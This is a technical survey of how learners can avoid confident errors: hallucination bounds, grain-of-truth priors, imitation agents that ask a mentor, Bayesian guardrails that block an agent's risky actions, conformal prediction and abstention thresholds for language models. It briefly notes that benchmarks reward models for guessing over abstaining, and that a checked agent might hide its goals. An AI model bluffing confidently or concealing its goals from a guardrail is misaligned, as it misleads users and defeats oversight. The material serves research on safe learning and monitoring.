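Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list "poor models" among the sources of false statements, and divide them into two kinds. In one, the model family can't represent the concept. In the other, the family is expressive enough, but the trained model is a bad fit. To measure the first kind, they turn a language model into a classifier that decides whether a response is valid, by checking whether the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test cases are half valid responses and half random errors. If opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any classifier from the family can reach, then the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

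2 · opt(G) − (valid responses per question) / (wrong responses per question) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the best classifier in the family is wrong 10% of the time on such questions, a well-calibrated model gives a wrong answer at least 19% of the time.

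"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it, as an example of a family that can't represent the concept. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives each completion the same probability after either prompt, and it is wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on.

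Counting letters may be closer to the second kind. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues think the two models had similar training data, and point out that such models receive the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters.

Errors can also occur when the hypothesis class does contain the truth. A large model could store everyone's birthday, but one person's birthday doesn't help to predict another's, so the class behaves like the class of all functions. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, the rate of false statements is close to the total probability of the statements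 missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) gives a similar account of that theorem and adds new lower bounds.

A system could avoid these errors by looking answers up in a database, using a calculator for sums, and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. Kalai and colleagues offer this system, which is the memorization algorithm with a calculator added, as proof that false statements aren't inevitable.

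Deployed language models often guess when they should abstain. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked for the title of his dissertation, three popular models each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. This is partly because of how developers grade models. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than nine times in ten. This would remove the incentive to guess when unsure, but it would not correct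 a model's overconfidence.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite earlier research in which leading language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. To improve this, they trained two small models on the models' own judgments. Each model invented tasks and judged eight times whether it could do each one, and its reward was the share of the eight judgments that matched the majority. On a test of how consistently the models judged their own tasks, one rose from 34% to 43% and the other from 39% to 48%. They also gained six or seven points on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, so some of the improvement was real. But a model that wrongly judges a task feasible all eight times still earns the full reward.

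### A grain of truth

A learner can use a very wide class without treating all its members equally. The grain-of-truth assumption states how much weight the truth needs. In the form that Taylor gave in the 2016 talk for MIRI, the true function f comes from an unknown distribution P, while the learner's prior is a different distribution, Q. The assumption is that for some number k and every function f,

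Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k.

The learner can be wrong about how likely each function is, as long as it doesn't underestimate any of them by more than a factor of k. Equivalently, the learner's distribution Q is a mixture that puts weight 1/k on the true distribution P and the remaining weight on an arbitrary distribution.

The inequality extends to any event, such as "this action causes a disaster", because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the functions for which it happens. So if the learner gives the event probability q, its true probability is at most kq. With k = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.001, the learner may go ahead only if q ≤ 0.000001. If the learner gives a disaster a probability of 1%, the bound is 10, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1.

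This bound applies to probabilities that the learner assigns before the run starts. After the learner has seen data D, the definition of conditional probability turns it into

P(event | D) ≤ k · (Q(D) / P(D)) · Q(event | D).

The ratio Q(D)/P(D) averages at most 1 over data drawn from P, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01, the factor k therefore becomes 100k, and the largest acceptable q falls from 0.000001 to 0.00000001.

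A wider class can require a larger k. If one function is certain to be the truth, its prior probability has to be at least 1/k. With equal weights on the 100 thresholds, k is 100. With equal weights on all 2¹⁰⁰ functions of the dose, k is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the learner's probability for a dose it hasn't seen stays at 50%, so it can never reach the required confidence there. A prior that favors simple functions does better if the truth is simple. If every extra bit in a function's shortest description halves its weight, a truth that takes 20 bits to describe gives a k of about a million, and one that takes 200 bits gives about 10⁶⁰.

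Taylor reported only unfinished work on this assumption. Initial results suggested that in some cases, such as supervised learning with inputs arriving one at a time, a learner could do fairly well while avoiding catastrophic behavior.

### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) derives a full guarantee from the assumption that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior weight. Its agent imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets, so one bad action could have permanent consequences. The agent starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator, such as all programs that run in linear time.

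1. Update the posterior over the models with each action that the demonstrator takes.
2. Keep every model whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to act.

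Suppose two models remain. One gives action A a probability of 60% and action B a probability of 40%, and the other gives each 50%. The agent then takes A with probability 50%, takes B with probability 40%, and asks the remaining 10% of the time.

The assumption is that the true model of the demonstrator is in the set. If its prior weight is w, it stays among the kept models for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. The agent also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

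|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

In their test, the agent recommends restaurants for a travel agency with three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent has 531,441 models of the human recommender and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked the human an average of about 487 times. No client left in 20 runs. With equal prior weights the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the agent did far better than its guarantee.

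Their main theorem shows that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The result is attractive because it requires no list of dangerous events. But the bound shrinks very slowly as the event's probability under the demonstrator falls. In a short run of ten steps with two possible actions, a true model with half of the prior weight, and α = 0.05, the bound is below 100% only for events with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹ under the demonstrator.

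Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The designer has to choose α well below w, which is unknown, and realizability is often infeasible because a computational model of a person never matches the person exactly. The restaurant example shows what a mismatch could do. In each of its models, the recommender chooses a Michelin-starred restaurant for a given client with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose the client wants one every Saturday and on no other day. The overall rate is 1/7, so the posterior settles on 1/3, the closest value. The models the agent keeps then agree, so it stops asking about stars and recommends a starred restaurant on a random third of nights. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the closest model rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator rarely will either, but they do not prove it.

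### Bounding the risk of an action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates could hide the correct one, so the guardrail instead looks for a cautious theory that is still plausible.

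Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and estimate the risk of an action at 1%, 50% and 99%. The average weighted by posterior probability is 6.4%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated risk. Here that is the second theory, which puts the risk at 50%, so the guardrail blocks the action. They don't say how much data is enough. If there is too little and the third theory is true, the 50% estimate is too low.

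Their other result covers data that aren't independent, and holds from the start. It relies on the fact that if the true theory has prior weight w, its posterior probability stays above δw for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail therefore keeps theories by the same rule as the imitator, with α below δw, and uses the highest of their risk estimates. If w is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail then keeps all three theories, and its estimate is 99%.

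Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on which of 1,024 possible theories was true. An episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, but the guardrail rejected almost every action as α approached zero. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of an action that was harmful half the time. In the middle range, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior.

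All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior weight. If every theory for the toxic drug is a threshold with 5% label noise, then after 1,000 labels the remaining theories all assign a 5% risk that 90 units won't help, and even the most cautious of them underestimates that risk by 90 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to obtain bounds from partial explanations, which could remove the need for one theory that models everything correctly. They also ask how to limit the excess caution and how to correct for errors in a neural network that only approximates the posterior.

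*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. The paper notes that more research is needed on whether the guardrail would guarantee absolute safety, especially if the agent it checks hides its goals.

The latest version of the argument is Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The authors consider a predictor that developers train to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, and that gives no prediction if releasing one seems too harmful. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most

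C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because sustained harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They haven't measured either number in a real system.

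This theorem defines harm according to the posterior, which they acknowledge "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". A predictor that reproduced a posterior certain of h₅₀ would recommend 90 units without violating the theorem. They write that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior is right about the real hazards.

### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

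*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, models each action as having some chance of causing an irreparable error. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding such an error in each round. This penalizes small risks heavily over time, since an agent with a 0.1% risk per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

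Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that, without further assumptions, any agent either keeps asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn online if mistakes were harmless, such as one of finite Littlestone dimension, and that what the agent learns about one input carries over to similar ones. Under these assumptions, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and its shortfall against the mentor approach zero as the run gets longer.

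The hypothesis class here describes the mentor's behavior, not the whole world, which makes realizability easier to satisfy. But the guarantee also depends heavily on the transfer assumption. A mentor who recommends 80 units of the toxic drug would refuse 81, so an agent that treats the two doses as similar can cause the harm it is supposed to avoid.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

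Unlike an ordinary hypothesis, which has to predict everything the learner might see, a partial hypothesis constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is based on partial hypotheses. In the simplest case, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution a Bayesian would use, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

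Suppose an agent's hypothesis is that doses from 50 to 80 units help at least 90% of patients, with no claim about other doses. A dose that helps is worth 1, a dose that doesn't is worth −1, and giving nothing is worth 0. At 60 units the worst case is a 90% success rate, worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent gives the dose. At 90 units the worst case is that the drug never helps, worth −1, so the agent gives nothing. It avoids the toxic doses without having a hypothesis about toxicity.

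The truth now only has to satisfy a hypothesis's claims, not match it in every detail, so a designer can leave out the parts of the world that are too complicated to model. Those claims must still be true. If the patients are older and only 40% of them benefit from 60 units, the dose is worth −0.2, but the agent gives it anyway. The claims must also be informative. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but an agent that relied on it alone would never give the drug.

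A learner that requires unanimity needs some penalty for vagueness if it uses partial hypotheses. If its class includes the hypothesis that allows every label everywhere, no data will eliminate that hypothesis, and the learner will abstain forever. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) supplies such a penalty. The learner may predict several labels at once, and each hypothesis may allow several labels for an input. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

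Suppose the true hypothesis allows only 0 below 50 units, only 1 from 50 to 80, and either label above 80. At 90 units, the prediction "0 or 1" is correct. At 60 units it is a mistake, even though it includes the true label, 1, because the hypothesis rules out 0 there. The learner can't detect this mistake from the label alone. Kosoy notes that this problem is closely related to "apple tasting", in which the learner gets feedback only when it makes one particular prediction.

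Kosoy shows that the best bound a learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, either constant, about √N or about N, depending on the hypothesis class. The bound is about N for the class of all such hypotheses over infinitely many inputs, because earlier rounds give no information about a new input and an adversary can make every prediction a mistake.

Even in the better groups, the bound on mistakes depends on the class containing the true hypothesis. If every hypothesis in the class is a threshold on dose, and only doses below 20 units are still undecided, then no hypothesis allows the drug to help at 60 units and fail at 90. If the drug does behave that way, the bound no longer applies.

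## Detecting misfit and calibrating abstention on fresh labels

A designer can also leave the class as it is and compare the learner's answers with labels the learner hasn't used. This comparison can test whether the class fits, or give the answers a new guarantee that doesn't depend on the class.

### Testing whether any hypothesis fits

A goodness-of-fit test computes the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the model were right, and rejects the model if that probability is below some limit, such as 5%. For the drug that is toxic above 80 units, h₅₀ disagreed with about 230 of 1,000 labels, 26 standard deviations above the expected 50. In the Bayesian version, the posterior predictive check, the designer repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates 1,000 labels from it, and counts the disagreements. Almost every simulated count lies between 30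 and 70, far below the observed 230.

This test depends on knowing the noise rate. If the learner estimates the noise rate from the same labels, it gets 23%, which predicts the 230 disagreements observed. To detect the misfit, the designer has to check where the disagreements occur. About 190 of them fall among the 200 labels from doses above 80, where random noise at 23% would produce about 46.

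A total count can also hide a small area of misfit. If the drug is toxic only at 100 units, h₅₀ disagrees with about 59 of the 1,000 labels, which is within the normal range. The designer could find the error by testing each dose separately, flagging any dose where at least five of its ten labels disagree. If the model is right, the chance of even one false alarm across the 100 doses is about 0.6%. If the drug is toxic at 100 units, that dose is almost certain to be flagged. But the designer has to think of splitting the data by dose, and inputs with many features can be split in far more ways than anyone could test.

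If a designer repeats an ordinary test each time a deployed learner receives a label, the test will eventually give a false alarm. A running test on the prediction loss avoids this by treating the labels as a series of bets. The designer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that at most 5% of the learner's answers are wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4.8, and each right one multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 5% are wrong, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. For h₅₀ on the toxic drug, where 23% of labels disagree, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 labels on average. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, bets in the opposite direction to certify that a language model's error rate is below a target.

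### Auditing confident answers

All these tests need labels for inputs that the learner answered. Under KWIK's feedback, the learner gets labels only when it abstains, and with two possible labels, those labels can never rule out every hypothesis. The designer therefore has to collect some labels that the learner didn't request.

Suppose a designer checks a random 1% of confident answers, and 5% of confident answers are wrong. The chance that a given confident answer is both wrong and checked is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The designer therefore finds the first error after about 2,000 confident answers on average, by which point the learner has made about 100 errors. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires about 6,000 confident answers.

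| Share of confident answers checked | Answers before the first exposed error | Labels used | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The number of labels needed to expose an error is the same in each row. Checking more often exposes an error sooner, but uses more labels if the learner is reliable, because the checks continue without finding anything.

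The designer has to check a random sample of answers. A designer who saves money by checking only the least confident ones would examine doses near 50, where h₅₀ is right, and miss the toxic doses at the far end of the range.

An audit can't reveal misfit in a region where it has no inputs. If no patient has received more than 80 units, h₅₀ passes every test, however many labels there are. A region that makes up 0.1% of inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. The designer can fill such gaps by assuming smoothness, for example that similar doses have similar effects, but can't check that assumption where there are no data.

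The designer also can't tell from a failed test which answers are still safe to use. Calibration addresses this by measuring how often the learner is wrong at each level of confidence.

### Choosing a confidence threshold on held-out labels

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a classifier that someone has already trained and a score for its confidence in each answer. A common score is the highest probability that the network gives to any label. The designer chooses a target error rate and a permitted failure probability δ, and sets aside m labeled examples that played no part in training. The algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk, then searches for a confidence threshold:

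1. Sort the m examples by confidence and take the more confident half.
2. Count the classifier's errors on these examples and compute an upper bound b on its true error rate at that threshold.
3. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, for log₂ m steps (rounded up). Return the last threshold and its bound.

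For k errors among n accepted examples, b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be very improbable. It solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / log₂ m,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. Dividing δ by the number of steps allows for the fact that each step is another chance for the bound to fail.

Suppose m is 1,024, δ is 0.05 and the target is 5%. There are ten steps, so the right-hand side is 0.005. The first three steps might go as follows.

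| Examples accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound b | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 1.6% | 3.6% | accept more |
| 768 | 35 | 4.6% | 6.9% | accept fewer |
| 640 | 15 | 2.3% | 4.4% | accept more |

The remaining seven steps narrow the range between 640 and 768. The observed error rate at 768 was below the target, but a sample of that size is too small to rule out a true rate of 6.9%.

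With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate on accepted inputs is at most the returned bound. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the classifier's hypothesis class is badly misspecified. The proof requires the held-out examples and future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee applies only to the returned bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv note can be far from the target error rate if the confidence score ranks inputs badly.

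For the toxic drug, suppose the learner answers with h₅₀ and its confidence is the dose's distance from 50. The toxic doses are among its most confident answers, so raising the confidence threshold discards correct answers first. At least 20% of the accepted answers are wrong at every threshold, so the returned bound is at least 20% with probability 1 − δ. Calibration shows the designer that this learner can't meet a 5% target, but it can't repair the learner.

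A better score would place the toxic doses last. With unlimited labels, the learner could then answer on 84 doses, four of them toxic, because 4/84 is just under the 5% target. It could avoid these four errors by stopping at 80.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. For each, they used half of a standard validation set for calibration and half for testing. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and under "top-5" scoring an answer is right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses.

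| Task and network | Target error | Share of images answered | Error on the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

The test error was below the returned bound in every reported run, but the guarantee reduces the share of images answered. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10, a 2% error limit leaves almost four in five images unanswered.

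### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the 1990s, outputs a set of plausible labels instead of choosing between one label and ⊥. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to reuse an existing model's predictions, not to solve the prediction problem from scratch. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps of its most widely used version:

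1. Choose a score that is high when the model fits an input and its label badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
2. Compute the score of each of n held-out examples with its true label.
3. Sort these scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

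Suppose the bar owner's model gives probabilities to a quiet evening, an argument and a fight. With 19 held-out evenings and α = 10%, q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new evening contains every outcome with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 60% to a fight, 30% to an argument and 10% to a quiet evening, the set is {fight, argument}, and a learner that needs a single answer abstains. If it gives 90% to a fight, the set is {fight}.

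The proof uses only the ranking of the scores, so it holds even if the model is bad. If the new evening comes from the same source as the 19 others, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among them. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being one of the 18 lowest, in which case the set contains the true outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are still valid but useless, because each is a random selection of labels just large enough to reach the required rate.

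The class fits the toxic drug poorly. Its model h₅₀ gives 95% probability to the label it favors and 5% to the other, but the other label is the true one on 23% of held-out examples. If α is 10%, q is 0.95, so every set contains both labels and the learner abstains at every dose. If α is 25%, q is 0.05, so every set contains only the label h₅₀ favors, and the learner recommends all twenty toxic doses. Its sets still contain the true label 77% of the time, which meets the guarantee of at least 75%.

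A 95% guarantee for the sets also allows more than 5% of the single answers to be wrong. If half of the inputs get both labels, those sets can't be wrong, so all the permitted errors can fall on the other half, and up to 10% of the single answers may be wrong. A designer who cares about the error rate when the learner answers needs a selective guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

### Exchangeability in place of realizability

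The ranking argument requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Patients whom a hospital calls in random order from a fixed list are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent because nobody is called twice. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes that exchangeable examples all have the same distribution. The assumption therefore excludes KWIK's adversary, who chooses the next input after seeing what the learner has learned, and trials in which later patients are older on average.

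Unlike realizability, exchangeability does not restrict the form of the true function, and a designer can sometimes ensure it by choosing the held-out examples at random. But conformal prediction's guarantee is weaker than KWIK's, because it covers only a rate averaged over all inputs and over the random choice of held-out examples, while KWIK guarantees accuracy on every input the learner answers.

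*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. The ranges could be right 95% of the time on average but always wrong for patients under 25, if they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else. Each patient would rather have conditional coverage, meaning a 95% chance that the range is right given that patient's own age, history and symptoms.

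Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) showed that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each exact input for every possible distribution. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has positive probability, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because the held-out data almost never include the new patient's exact features, and without assuming smoothness, the outcome at that point could be any value. The result doesn't apply when there are only 100 possible doses, because the designer can calibrate each dose separately. That takes at least 19 labels per dose for a 95% guarantee and is close to memorization.

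Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. An overall guarantee of 1 − 0.05 · s achieves this. For s = 10%, the overall guarantee is 99.5%, so at most 0.5% of all patients get a wrong range. Even if all of them belong to one group of 10%, only 5% of that group are affected. The paper's main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this simple one.

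They describe the resulting ranges as generally extremely wide. How much wider they get depends on the problem. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is only about 43% wider than a 95% range, but if large errors are more common it can be many times wider. For the drug with 5% of labels flipped, a set with a single label misses at least 5% of the time, so to keep misses to 0.5% overall, at least nine doses in ten must get both labels.

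*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean outcome at a given input. A KWIK learner estimates this mean from noisy labels, so calibration can't provide the KWIK guarantee without some assumption about the true function.

More is possible when the designer names groups in advance, such as men under 25, because calibrating separately within each group gives 95% coverage in each. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by giving each patient the widest range that any of their groups requires. The ranges stay close to the best of their kind if the collection of groups has a small VC dimension compared with s times the number of held-out examples. But the designer still has to name the groups in which the model might fail, which is a version of the original problem.

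### Abstention in language models

Recent work applies these methods to language models that may decline to answer. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered questions, however, can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Under a 10% limit, nine right answers offset one wrong one, so the error rate can cross the limit more than once as the threshold changes. For this reason, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem doesn't directly apply.

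Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a distribution on which a published calibration method exceeds its error limit, even though all the data are independent draws from that distribution. The method considers thresholds at which the number of held-out errors, plus one, is at most α times the number of answers, and picks the one that answers the most questions. With 200 answers and a 10% limit, that allows 19 errors. The method fails partly because it uses the same labels to select the threshold and to check it, so it can favor thresholds at which the held-out sample happened to contain few errors.

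Their correction starts from an anchor, a threshold whose error rate is known to be below the limit, and lets the search go only a little further. The distance depends on the anchor's margin, which is the share of questions it answers times the gap between its error rate and the limit. If the anchor answers half of all questions with a 6% error rate and the limit is 10%, the margin is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. With 1,000 held-out questions, their formula then lets the search pass at most 20 of them beyond the anchor, which raises the share answered by up to about two percentage points. In experiments on three sets of questions, the method answered usefully more questions than the anchor alone, but it was conservative when margins were small. The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples, so the error rate at a particular threshold may still exceed the limit.

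No choice of threshold can help much if the model is wrong too often. Kotte calculates the least a system must abstain to bring an error rate of μ down to α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If a model gets 24 of 100 questions wrong and the limit on its error rate among answered questions is 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of questions on average, even if it declines only those it would have got wrong. Five models had an average error rate of 80% on the factual questions in NQ Open, which raises the minimum to 78%. Kotte tried three ways of certifying a threshold in 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and error limit. At limits of 20% or less, the three methods certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations. None of these broke its limit on the test data in the main run. Most of the failures to certify came from models that were too inaccurate for the limit, which is useful to know before deployment.

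Averages can hide bad results for some groups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for all questions, then changed the mix of groups in the test data. The error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative arranges questions in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty, and calibrates a threshold for each branch. On a set of school science questions, two of the three models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, though their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of the two models abstained on everything, and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

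Many systems set thresholds on held-out data without any such proof. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this and states that it doesn't claim conformal validity, for example when the data change.

### When the inputs change

A calibrated threshold can fail when new inputs differ from the held-out ones used to calibrate it. In 16 cases, Kotte calibrated a threshold on one data set with a 10% error limit and applied it to another. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, so staying within the limit would have meant declining to answer at least a third of them. In a milder test, which split the data in their original order to imitate gradual change, the error rate exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases.

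Adaptive conformal inference, an online method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed α with a working level that it updates as each label arrives. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a set that misses the true label lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger. A set that contains the label raises the level by 0.0005, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. If the level falls to zero, the method outputs every label and can't miss. Over a long run, about 5% of sets therefore miss, however the data are generated.

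This removes the exchangeability assumption, but long-run average coverage gives little information about any one prediction. A method that output every label 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise, regardless of the input, would also achieve 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues use the same construction to show that even conditional coverage is meaningless unless the sets are informative. The adaptive method also responds to a change only after a miss, and it needs the true label after every prediction.

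Kotte reports that an adaptive threshold also broke the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. However, the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which would make the system answer more questions, so this result is weak evidence about adaptive methods. Another monitor received the true label for every question, including those the model declined, and answered only when it could certify the error rate. It never broke the limit, and it answered 65% to 97% of questions on other data where the limit was achievable. Kotte also proves that if labels arrive only for answered questions and the data can change arbitrarily, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee staying within the limit, because it can detect a change only by answering, and by then it may be wrong.

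### Where one error is too many

Taylor and colleagues objected that conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which they regarded as only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. They also objected that the 5% of errors it permits could include a catastrophic one, but this objection applies to any guarantee about an average.

A designer could respond by setting a much smaller error rate, but the number of held-out labelled examples, n, limits how small it can be. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that conformal prediction has to output every label when α is below 1/(n + 1). A 5% error rate therefore needs at least 19 held-out examples. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 decisions to 1%, a designer could limit the chance of error in each decision to one in 100,000, which needs 99,999 examples. The threshold q would then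 be the worst score in the held-out sample, so one mislabelled example could make every set include every label. This may be acceptable for a task such as sorting mail, where labelled examples are easy to collect and mistakes are independent of what the system does. More examples from the old situation don't help when an agent's actions change what it encounters next.

Another reply is that a measured error rate of 5% may be more trustworthy than KWIK's proven rate of zero, which holds only if the class contains the truth. This is a good reason to prefer calibration when people can notice and correct mistakes, but it doesn't answer the objection, because 5% is still too high for a decision that can't be undone. In such a case the measurement is useful mainly because it shows that the system shouldn't make that decision alone.
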